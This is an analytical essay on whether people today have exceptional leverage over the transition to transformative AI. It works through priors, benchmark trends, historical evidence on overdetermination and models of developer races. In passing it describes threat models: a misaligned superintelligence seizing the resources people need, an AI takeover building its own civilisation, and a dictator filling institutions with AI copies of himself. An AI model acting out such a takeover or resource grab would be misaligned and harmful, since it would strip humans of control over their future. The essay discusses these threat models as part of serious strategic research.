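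Suppose we set both priors from MacAskill's starting point, and that a hundred trillion people will ever live, ten billion of them during the transition. A person who doesn't know when she lives then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of living during the transition and a 1 in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential people. If those million all live during the transition, learning that she does too raises her chance of being one of them to 1 in 10,000. Much of the remaining uncertainty depends on facts she can check, such as whether she has money, works on AI or is one of the few people trying to influence the long-run future.

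L might instead mean that her generation as a whole has more leverage than any other. With 10,000 generations of ten billion people, the prior for this is also 1 in 10,000, and learning T could in principle make her certain of L. The main obstacle is then uncertainty about whether the most influential people live at the transition, rather than the tiny prior. Progress in AI does not resolve that uncertainty.

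MacAskill conceded part of this in his reply to Ord. He agreed that if we are unsure how to set the prior, distinctive features of the present, such as how early we live and how small the population still is, could outweigh his choice of prior. Another commenter thought this only replaced one coincidence with another, because it would be surprising for a random person to find herself so early in such a long history. Perhaps the future is short, or we are living in a simulation, or early people don't have unusual influence.

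One comment on the post illustrated the worry about simulations with priors of 0.1% for the hinge hypothesis, 10% for the simulation hypothesis, and 1% for the existence of convincing but mistaken arguments. If any of the three would make the present look like the hinge of history, then observing that it looks this way multiplies each probability by about nine, and we are probably in a simulation. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the 10% prior, which AI benchmarks can't help us choose. Carl Shulman also argued that the possibility makes little practical difference, because simulated people can affect hardly anything beyond their own lives. Most of the good that people in our position might do therefore depends on their being real.

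### When the future may be short

MacAskill's prior assumes a long future. Mogensen shows how much that prior changes if we are unsure how many people are still to come. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. If we don't know N, we average 1/N over its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, which gives E(1/N), where E now stands for expected value rather than evidence.

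The calculation should use E(1/N), the expected value of 1/N, where N is the population. Using 1/E(N) instead can give a very different answer. If N is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000,000, E(1/N) is about 1 in 2, while 1/E(N) is about 1 in 500,000.

Mogensen considers a 10% chance that the current generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. This possibility alone adds 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. MacAskill's figure for a future with a trillion trillion people was 1 in a million trillion, at least thirteen orders of magnitude lower. Even his more cautious figure of 1 in 100 million is about 1,300 times lower.

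William Kiely had raised the same problem in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* In one of his examples, civilisation has a 10% chance of ending this century and otherwise lasts for 1,000 centuries. If it ends this century, no later century can be more influential, so the prior that this century is the most influential of those remaining is about 10.1%. Dividing one by the expected number of centuries gives about 0.1%, which must be too low.

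MacAskill agreed that he had averaged incorrectly, but argued that longtermists should still focus on futures with large populations, because being the most influential person in a short future is much less important. Kiely answered that a future may be short because people failed to prevent their own extinction when they could have. Those people would have had enormous influence, even though hardly anyone came after them.

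Kiely is right about that case, but the average also includes futures in which nobody could have prevented the catastrophe. People alive now would rank as the most influential in those futures only because nobody came later to outrank them. As another commenter pointed out, such futures add a lot to the probability of being the most influential but very little to the expected value of acting. So Mogensen's correction raises the prior, but it isn't evidence that people can do much about the danger.

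Direct work can be worthwhile even if L is improbable. In 2019, MacAskill thought it plausible that people should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the hinge hypothesis were true, whether its probability was 30% or 0.1%. A small chance of enormous leverage can outweigh a large chance of very little. A donor who reasons this way needs to know both how large her leverage would be and how likely it is, and a forecast of AI's arrival doesn't give her either number.

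### Karnofsky's chain of probabilities

Karnofsky's 2021 post *Forecasting transformative AI* makes a much stronger case that the era is eventful than that the people living in it have high leverage. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He needed two more steps to get from its arrival to the claim that this is the most important century.

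| Step | Probability given the steps before it | Probability so far | What the step concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2100 | about 2/3 | 67% | Arrival |
| Humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events | at least 1/2 | 33% | Consequences |
| Whatever replaces them can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation that lasts for billions of years | at least 1/2 | 17% | Consequences |

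He put the overall chance that this is the most important century, "in one sense or another", at 15–30%. The second step has some bearing on influence, because if humans lose control, people in later centuries will have few chances to shape events. But no step covers whether people alive now can change what replaces them. If we added one with a probability of 1 in 5, the chance of all four would be about 3%.

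Karnofsky wrote the post for readers who found such claims too wild to take seriously, as he had at first. He began with a prior much like MacAskill's, that any given century has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important if civilisation lasts for billions of years.

He then argued that this century is unusual. It comes very early in history, and the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier ones combined. If people will eventually build a galaxy-wide civilisation, probably within the next 1,000 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. That was still only about a hundredth of his own estimate, and he looked to evidence about AI to make up the difference.

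Some of that evidence did not depend on details of the technology. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky then co-led, had published a report that considered only how long people had been trying to build artificial general intelligence, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. Its best guesses for the probability that they would succeed were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. On these estimates, T was never very improbable for someone who knew she lived in the 21st century, even before she looked at what AI systems could do.

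Karnofsky's case is strong as a defence of T. Like Ord's prior for a lock-in, his 1 in 1,000 is a prior for an event, in this case the founding of a lasting civilisation. It doesn't give the probability that people now can influence that event, so making up the hundredfold difference would not establish L.

His best reply to the sceptics is that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and we should distrust any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. A rule such as "assume your own time is ordinary" is right for almost everyone, but it misleads the people for whom the answer matters most. Still, people in a high-leverage era are justified in rejecting the rule only if they have evidence that distinguishes them from people who live through an equally dramatic period and can do nothing about it.

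### Why MacAskill changed his mind

By 2025 MacAskill had moved much closer to Karnofsky's position. Most of the reasons he gave in his interview with 80,000 Hours bear on T. AI systems were doing well on benchmarks that tested whether they could do machine learning research, which he called "the crucial ability". The computing power behind them and the efficiency of their algorithms were both growing very fast.

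He also had a reason to expect the transition soon. Investment in AI was rising from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. The next five to ten years should therefore bring more progress towards human-level AI than any other decade. By the same argument, if human-level AI has not arrived when that growth ends, its chance of arriving in any given year should fall.

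The success of detailed reasoning about Covid, solar power and AI is harder to classify. In 2019 MacAskill distrusted arguments for the hinge hypothesis much as we would distrust the shuffling if someone dealt a pack of cards in perfect order. A good record of prediction is a reason to trust the reasoning more, but this record consists of forecasts of what would happen. MacAskill mentions that some of the forecasters made far more than market returns by betting on their views, which an investor can do without being able to change anything. Comparable evidence for L would be a record of correct predictions about what particular interventions would achieve.

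One of his reasons does bear on L. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found them frustrating, because he thought the ideas were too speculative to have much effect. He now thinks the work has enormously influenced how people discuss AI, and hopes early research on other neglected problems could do the same. He also thinks the world is doing very little to prepare for an intelligence explosion, which leaves more for each additional person to do.

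The seminars are evidence that a few people working early can change what others think about, but they don't show that leverage is exceptional today. MacAskill doesn't say how much they changed the likely outcome. They also took place more than a decade before his interview, when far fewer people worked on the subject, so their success might be better evidence of high leverage in 2012 than of high leverage now.

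### The evidence in late 2026

The case for T has become much stronger since that interview. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. The first score in the series was about 137, and in November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above what the earlier trend would have predicted. They also found that the amount of new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

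Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before its release the model, which goes by both names, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and wrote a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. MacAskill considered this ability crucial, and it seems to be arriving quickly.

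Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. High benchmark scores therefore exaggerate how close the models are to replacing a research staff, but a transition could still come within a few years.

Nearly all of this is evidence about when the transition will come. Anthropic's estimate may be an exception, because AI that leads research could change what people can achieve even if they already knew the timing. Money might buy far more safety research than before, or human researchers might have less to contribute. We cannot tell from the estimate alone which effect will be larger.

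Better forecasts can still help people choose between projects. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of outreach to high school and college students, which seems much less valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. A donor who expects it in 2027 should probably fund something else, but she still has to find out whether the alternative would achieve much.

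### Observations that would bear on leverage

To learn about L, we need observations that would be more likely if people had exceptional leverage than if the transition were coming and they had little. Several kinds would qualify:

- Outcomes that differ with who acts. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, one reader recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons and campaigned for liberal democracies to build them before totalitarian states did. His foresight shows that he understood what was coming. To judge his influence, we would need to know what would have happened without him.
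- Actors who respond to pressure. If a company delayed a profitable model because outsiders objected to its safety testing, this would be evidence that outsiders can affect the transition. A promise that costs the company nothing would be much weaker evidence.
- Effects that people can predict. Advocates of a law or a grant could write down in advance what they expect it to change, and others could later check whether they were right.
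- Work that nobody else will do. If a research project loses its funding and nobody takes it up for years, the original funder was probably making a difference. If three other groups publish the same result within months, she probably wasn't.

Evidence of this kind doesn't need a Bayes factor in the millions to be useful. In the invented example, P(T) is 0.9 and P(L|T) is 0.2. Suppose we observe something that leaves P(T) unchanged but, given that the transition is near, is four times as likely if L is true as if it is false. P(L|T) then rises to 0.5 and P(L) to about 0.45, whereas certainty about T alone would have raised P(L) only to 0.2.

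## Outcomes that would be the same whoever acts

An outcome is overdetermined if it has enough independent causes that removing or changing one actor would leave it the same. Suppose a dam above a town has two rotten gates, and either one will flood the town when it gives way. An engineer knows this and is able to repair the gates, but she has time to repair only one. She has no leverage over whether the town floods, because the other gate will flood it anyway.

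Suppose two floodgates are about to fail, either failure would flood a town, and an engineer has time to repair only one. She cannot prevent the flood alone, but two engineers could by repairing one gate each, so an outcome that is fixed for one person may be open to a group. The single engineer may also have more influence than she seems to. If her gate would fail at midnight and the other at dawn, repairing hers gives people six more hours to leave, which can change how many drown even though the flood is overdetermined.

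### Arrival, date and consequences

People who call transformative AI inevitable may mean that somebody will build it whatever anyone else does, that it will come at about the same date regardless, or that its consequences will be the same regardless. Evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for another.

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone in 1876. If Bell had been ill that winter, the telephone would almost certainly have arrived at about the same time. But only one of them could win the monopoly, so the ownership of the new industry did depend on Bell. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber pointed out in 1917 that the courts took years to decide who owned the telephone, and that their decision came down to a few hours between the two filings.

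Similarly, it may be certain that somebody will build transformative AI, but not when. Ten more years could give safety researchers and legislators time to finish work they otherwise never would. Even if the date is fixed too, people can still affect who builds the technology, how carefully the developers test it and what laws they have to obey. A developer who says that a rival would take its place if it stopped is claiming that the technology would arrive anyway, and perhaps on the same date. People lose their leverage over how things go only if the consequences would be the same too.

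The claim about consequences has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker claim is that building the technology leads to the same result whoever builds it, which leaves open whether anyone will. The stronger claim is that the same result will follow whatever people do, including anything they do to stop it. This requires a separate argument that nobody can prevent the technology from arriving.

### Disaster by default and success by default

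The best-known pessimistic case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well, rather than by writing its goals directly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to match what its makers wanted only in conditions like those of its training. In their view, a superintelligence with almost any other goals would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and people could not stop it from taking them.

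If this is right, it hardly matters whether the builder is American or Chinese, or whether its safety team has 50 members or 500. But Yudkowsky and Soares still think people can affect the outcome. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt and enforce it by monitoring advanced chips. In their view, nearly all the leverage is over whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether people find much better methods first. They are extremely pessimistic about what would happen if it were built, and their proposal makes sense only if they have more hope of preventing that.

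In the optimistic case, alignment turns out to be easy. Customers want products that do what they ask, and companies' ordinary efforts to satisfy them may be enough to keep even a superintelligence under human control. An extra safety researcher would then achieve very little, because the catastrophe she worked to prevent would not have happened anyway.

She might still have leverage over who controls the AI. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Alignment works perfectly in this example, and who owns the AI matters more as it becomes easier to make AI obey its owner.

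An optimist might go further and say that the owner doesn't matter either, because moral views will converge. On this view, whoever ends up in charge will have excellent advice and plenty of time to think, and so will reach the correct moral view and act on it. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this possibility and a less demanding one, in which only some people find the correct view but they get most of what they want by trading with everyone else. They think neither is likely to happen by default.

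Even with convergence, people would still have leverage over whether civilisation survives long enough to converge. Whether it converges might also depend on who wins, although convergence was supposed to make the winner irrelevant. Moral progress often comes from open debate, in which people have to defend their views against objections, and according to the Forethought essay, a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument.

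### What a little more effort adds

Hardly anyone is certain of disaster or of success, so it helps to know how quickly leverage shrinks as an outcome becomes more certain. A simple model uses the logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Here p is the probability that things go well, and x combines everything that bears on it, such as the difficulty of the problem and the amount of work people have done. Adding 1 to x multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. If a little more effort adds a small fixed amount to x, it adds to p in proportion to the slope of the curve, which is p(1 − p):

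- if p is 0.5, the slope is 0.25
- if p is 0.1 or 0.9, the slope is 0.09
- if p is 0.01 or 0.99, the slope is about 0.01

The same piece of work therefore changes the probability of success about 25 times as much when success and failure are equally likely as when either is 99% likely. A project that adds 0.1 to x raises p from 50% to about 52.5%, but from 1% to only about 1.1%. Similarly, an hour's revision is most likely to change the exam result of a student close to the pass mark.

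In this model, someone who thinks alignment is very unlikely to succeed also has a reason to look for another problem whose outcome is less certain. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that governments will prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and a 1% chance that it goes well if somebody builds it. She counts either as success. If a unit of effort would add the same small amount to x for either problem, working on prevention raises her overall chance of success ten times as much as working on alignment.

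A movement can also have high leverage when one person acting alone has little. Starting from 1%, the first full unit of x adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of success. A later unit, which raises the chance from about 27% to 50%, adds 23. Until p reaches 50%, each contribution makes the next one more valuable, so people who would achieve almost nothing separately may achieve a lot if enough of them act.

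This assumes that effort adds steadily to x, and nobody has measured whether it does for AI. Years of work on a treaty might have no effect until the last major power signed, and then have their full effect at once. But on any curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, people have the most leverage when the result is in real doubt.

### Doubt about whether the outcome is settled

A person who gives alignment a 50% chance of success may think that the situation is finely balanced, or she may think that alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and have no idea which. Suppose she thinks the chance of success, p, is 0.99 if alignment is easy and 0.01 if it is hard. Extra effort achieves very little in either case, and the expected slope is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 if the situation were finely balanced.

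More generally, if we are unsure of p, and our estimates of it have mean m and variance V, the expected slope is:

m(1 − m) − V

In this model, the overall probability m therefore sets only an upper limit on leverage. In the example, m is 0.5 and V is 0.24, so little of the apparent leverage is real. Surveys of experts' probability estimates for an AI catastrophe do not measure V, so they cannot show how much difference people can make.

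Uncertainty also limits how far an argument for inevitability can reduce leverage. Suppose a donor's project would do 100 units of good if the outcome is still open, but she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is settled. The project's expected value is then 10 units, a tenfold reduction. For a millionfold reduction, she would have to be 99.9999% sure that the outcome was settled, and nothing we know about alignment or the AI industry justifies that much confidence.

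A tenfold discount could still easily reverse a close decision between spending money now and investing it. Discounts also multiply. If the donor also has only a 10% chance of choosing a project that helps when the outcome is open, 10 units become 1. But a small chance of enormous leverage can still justify acting, just as a small chance that the hinge hypothesis is true can. The donor should ask which project would do the most good if the outcome is open, since her choice makes no difference if it is settled.

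### What simultaneous discoveries show

The classic evidence for inevitability is that different people often make the same discovery independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists about 150 cases. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four observers discovered sunspots in 1611. Ogburn argued that this happens because inventions depend on what a culture already has. Once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to combine them.

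The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, suggesting that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. He thought a genius does the work of many less talented scientists. On this view, losing a genius would slow science down, but others would eventually make the same discoveries.

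Merton also saw a problem with the lists. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he observed that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so we don't know how many people have to try before success becomes likely. He wrote that if funders cut the number of people trying far enough, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable". A worldwide halt of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares propose would cut that number, so the lists are not good evidence that it would fail.

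Lists of examples also don't show how common independent discovery is. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects would eventually be beaten in this way. Structural biologists record nearly all the protein structures they solve in a shared database, and 2.9% of those structures were solved independently by more than one team. For American patents, the figure is at most about 0.02%.

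These rates suggest that most discoveries have few people close to making them. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else will publish an idea its discoverer has abandoned, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. But important problems attract more people. The protein cluster that drew the most work received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If the annual chance is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main advances in science are robust to the loss of individual scientists, but the smaller ones are not. The ideas most likely to be lost are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards.

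Whether transformative AI arrives does not depend on who acts, as long as many companies and governments want it and are trying to build it. The evidence from simultaneous discovery makes it unlikely that any single researcher or company is indispensable to its arrival. It is weaker evidence about the date. Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous discoveries includes Mendel's work on heredity, which he presented in 1865 and three botanists rediscovered in 1900. If two possible dates for transformative AI were that far apart, the people who determined which one it was would have a great deal of influence.

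We can learn almost nothing about consequences from a list of discoveries, because it records what people found and not what they did with it. The consequences of AI may also depend on small branches of research. For example, a method for checking whether a model is lying could matter enormously, yet so few people may be working on it that if one gives up, nobody takes their place.

Companies that build similar systems may also be less independent than they look. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of how science changed when the First World War cut most of the contact between scientists on the two sides. The topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Some of the similarity between rival AI systems probably comes from developers reading each other's work rather than from a lack of other ways to build them.

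### Leaders who died in office

Studies of political leaders address consequences more directly, because they examine what people do with power. Leaders often lose office because their country is already changing, for example in a recession, so changes that follow a new leader may not be due to that leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths is usually unrelated to conditions in the country.

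For each death they compared economic growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after, and they found that the changes were larger than the countries' usual ups and downs. They estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. In one dramatic case, China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. They found no effect when they repeated the test with dates five or six years too early, which suggests that the changes were not already under way when the leaders died.

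Leaders' deaths provide a good test of overdetermination because we can compare each leader with the person who actually took over. If economic and social forces determined growth whoever was in charge, the replacement would have made no difference. Growth did not change on average after a leader died, but it improved in some countries and worsened in others, as we would expect if leaders differ in quality.

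The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, and it was especially strong where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Democratic institutions may prevent leaders from changing much, or voters may replace one leader with a similar one. If the same pattern holds for AI, the character of the people in control will matter most where nobody can overrule them. People who create checks on that control beforehand could then have more influence than those who try to choose the right person.

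Five years of growth is very different from the permanent future of civilisation, and a president has far more power than a donor or a researcher. It can also be very hard to tell which leaders make things better. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Even if a country's future depended heavily on who led it, outsiders could have little leverage because they would not know whom to support.

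*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) used a different source of luck. It compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Countries where an attempt succeeded should be similar to those where one failed, since a few centimetres can decide whether a bullet kills. Reason's *Kill Joy* reports 298 attempted and 59 successful assassinations. A move towards democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed.

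Some of that gap might come from the failed attempts, if rulers who survive them become more repressive. Even so, a difference of a few centimetres changed how some countries were governed, so larger forces had not already determined the outcome. Those moments were pivotal, but they are only weak evidence of leverage, because chance can decide an outcome that nobody is able to steer. For AI, the study is a reason to doubt confident stories in which economic pressure determines everything, but it doesn't estimate how much a deliberate effort to influence the technology would achieve.

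### Junctures at which nothing changes

Political scientists define the term "critical juncture" in different ways. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier, who studied eight Latin American countries, defined it as "a period of significant change" that is thought to leave different legacies in different countries. This is close to an eventful era. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it instead as a relatively short period when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, powerful people have more options, and their choices may have much larger effects.

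On this definition, a juncture can be critical even if nothing changes. A government might come within a few votes of adopting a new constitution and keep the old one. A handful of legislators could have sent the country in another direction, but a historian who looked only for change would miss the episode. A period of enormous change, meanwhile, may not be a critical juncture if earlier conditions had already determined where it would lead.

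We can't tell from the definition whether the present is a critical juncture for AI, but we can tell what evidence to look for. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend reconstructing decisions in detail and asking what would have happened if the people involved had made a different choice that was realistically open to them. If a government came close to requiring licences for large AI models and dropped the plan after one minister changed sides, that would be better evidence of leverage than any number of new models. If every licensing proposal failed by a wide margin in every country, that would suggest the constraints had not loosened.

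### Why survival may be settled while the quality of the future is not

Some people who care about the long-run future think they can affect it only by preventing extinction. They expect the effects of everything else to fade over the centuries, leaving the future much the same whoever acts now. In his Forethought essay, written in reply, MacAskill argues that an effect matters for the very long run if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably makes the future better or worse.

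His comparisons show why an effect must meet all these conditions. He likens history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably until the ball settles in a slot, and to a ball that rolls over hills until it comes to rest in a valley. The roulette ball could have landed elsewhere, and it stays where it lands, but a gambler who nudged the wheel could not predict the result, so she has no leverage. The rolling ball's resting place would be permanent and easy to predict, but it might be the same deep valley wherever the ball started.

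Most of MacAskill's argument is about how effects could last. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still followed the constitution. Rulers could stop ageing, and people could design the values of the next generation, most of whom might be AIs. A group that secured power for ten years could use the time to secure another twenty, then another forty. These mechanisms make permanence much more plausible than history would suggest, but they do not show that people acting now can affect what becomes permanent.

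A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several such institutions or immortal rulers had conflicting values. They might compete until only those favoured by natural selection were left. If selection always favoured the same traits, the starting values would not matter in the end. MacAskill's argument contains a partial answer. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them, and competition by conquest would stop. That depends on the military technology of the distant future, which nobody knows much about.

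He also estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is mainly about how eventful the century will be, not how much influence people will have, because uncertainty can fall without anyone influencing anything. For example, if researchers discovered that alignment had been easy all along, we would become much less uncertain about the future even though nobody had changed it.

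MacAskill argues more persuasively against treating extinction as a special case. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50%. On these rough figures, the probability that nobody takes our place is about a quarter, so even someone working to prevent extinction is largely affecting which civilisation this region has, rather than whether it has one.

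An AI takeover raises the same issue, because the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. A takeover would be bad for the long run only if this civilisation would be worse than a human one. Someone willing to make that judgement cannot consistently refuse to compare one human future with another. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after somebody builds aligned superintelligence. Humanity survives in both cases, but the resulting societies could be very different.

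Far more people are also trying to secure survival than to make an already comfortable future as good as it could be. Almost everyone, including the people who run AI companies, wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe, so if one safeguard fails there may be others. As MacAskill points out, a future could be wonderful by our standards and still fall far short of what was possible, and the loss would be easy to overlook.

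To illustrate how much might be at stake, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that the future, if we survive, will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20% of that 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If survival is 99% likely and the future is only 1% as good as it could be, the second gain is 9,801 times the first. The more confident we are that humanity will survive, the larger the share of the remaining value that depends on how good the future is.

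The figure of 36 compares the sizes of two problems, but a donor also needs to know how much her money would change each one. MacAskill suspects that the quality of the future is harder to improve than the chance of survival. He considers this the strongest argument against his view, and because of it he rates the two kinds of work as only roughly comparable. If the same effort removed 36 times as large a fraction of the risk to survival as of the shortfall in quality, the donor would have no reason, based on his figures, to prefer either.

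## How competition between developers and states limits influence

Competition can lead to the same outcome no matter who acts, because if anyone holds back, someone else takes their place. It also makes the period more eventful, because companies spend more and release models sooner when they fear a rival will beat them. The same fear convinces each company that behaving differently would be too risky. These pressures are known as race dynamics.

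A leading company might be 24 months from building transformative AI, with its nearest rival two months behind and moving at the same speed. If the leader's chief executive decided the work was too dangerous and stopped it, customers, investors and many of her engineers would move to the rival, which would finish in month 26. Her decision would delay transformative AI by two months, while the same decision at the rival company would not delay it.

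Her decision also changes who finishes first. Suppose her company's AI would have had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's a 12% chance, and each month of delay lowers the rival's figure by 0.2 percentage points because safety researchers use the time. If she stops, the rival finishes two months later than her company would have, which lowers its figure to 11.6%, still worse than 10%. She would need a ten-month lead for stopping to break even. She might do better to stay in the race and spend her two-month lead on extra testing, though she would then have no lead left.

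### How much time a pause would buy

In late 2026 the two leading developers are almost level. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and eight days later Hong reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it at the top of Epoch's index. OpenAI's earlier model had recently been slightly ahead, scoring 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress.

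Which developer is ahead also depends on the test. Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra at software engineering by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a newer benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and biology, but found it poor at software engineering. If either company stopped developing models, the other would probably replace it within weeks.

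The next rivals are further behind. Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the numbers that determine how they behave. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched each model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gaps could be longer.

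Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, and never by less than four. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, but that is a gap in scores, and even a small one can take a long time to close.

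A lag of this kind also measures how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level, while the possible length of a pause depends on the time the rival will need to catch up. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, closing that gap would take almost seven months. The catch-up time is longer than the lag because the leaders have recently improved faster than the trend, and a follower improving only at the trend rate would need longer to make the same gains.

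Followers also depend on leaders. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger models, a method called distillation, and would lose this source of progress if the leaders stopped. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that American export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Policy therefore partly determines the gap, and a government that widens it also increases the time that a later pause would gain.

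How long a decision can delay AI development depends mainly on how many developers it binds. One company acting alone might delay it by a few weeks. An American law that stopped every American developer might delay it by three months to a year, and an agreement that included China could delay it much longer. It would be hard to slow China by persuading individual companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China, so if one Chinese company dropped out, another could replace it.

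### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical treatment of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

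A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by taking more risks.

The simplest version assumes that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

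- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ.
- It would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). At that point no team gains by changing its safety level if the others keep theirs, so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers it to 60%.

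Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. This table applies their formulas with μ set to 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

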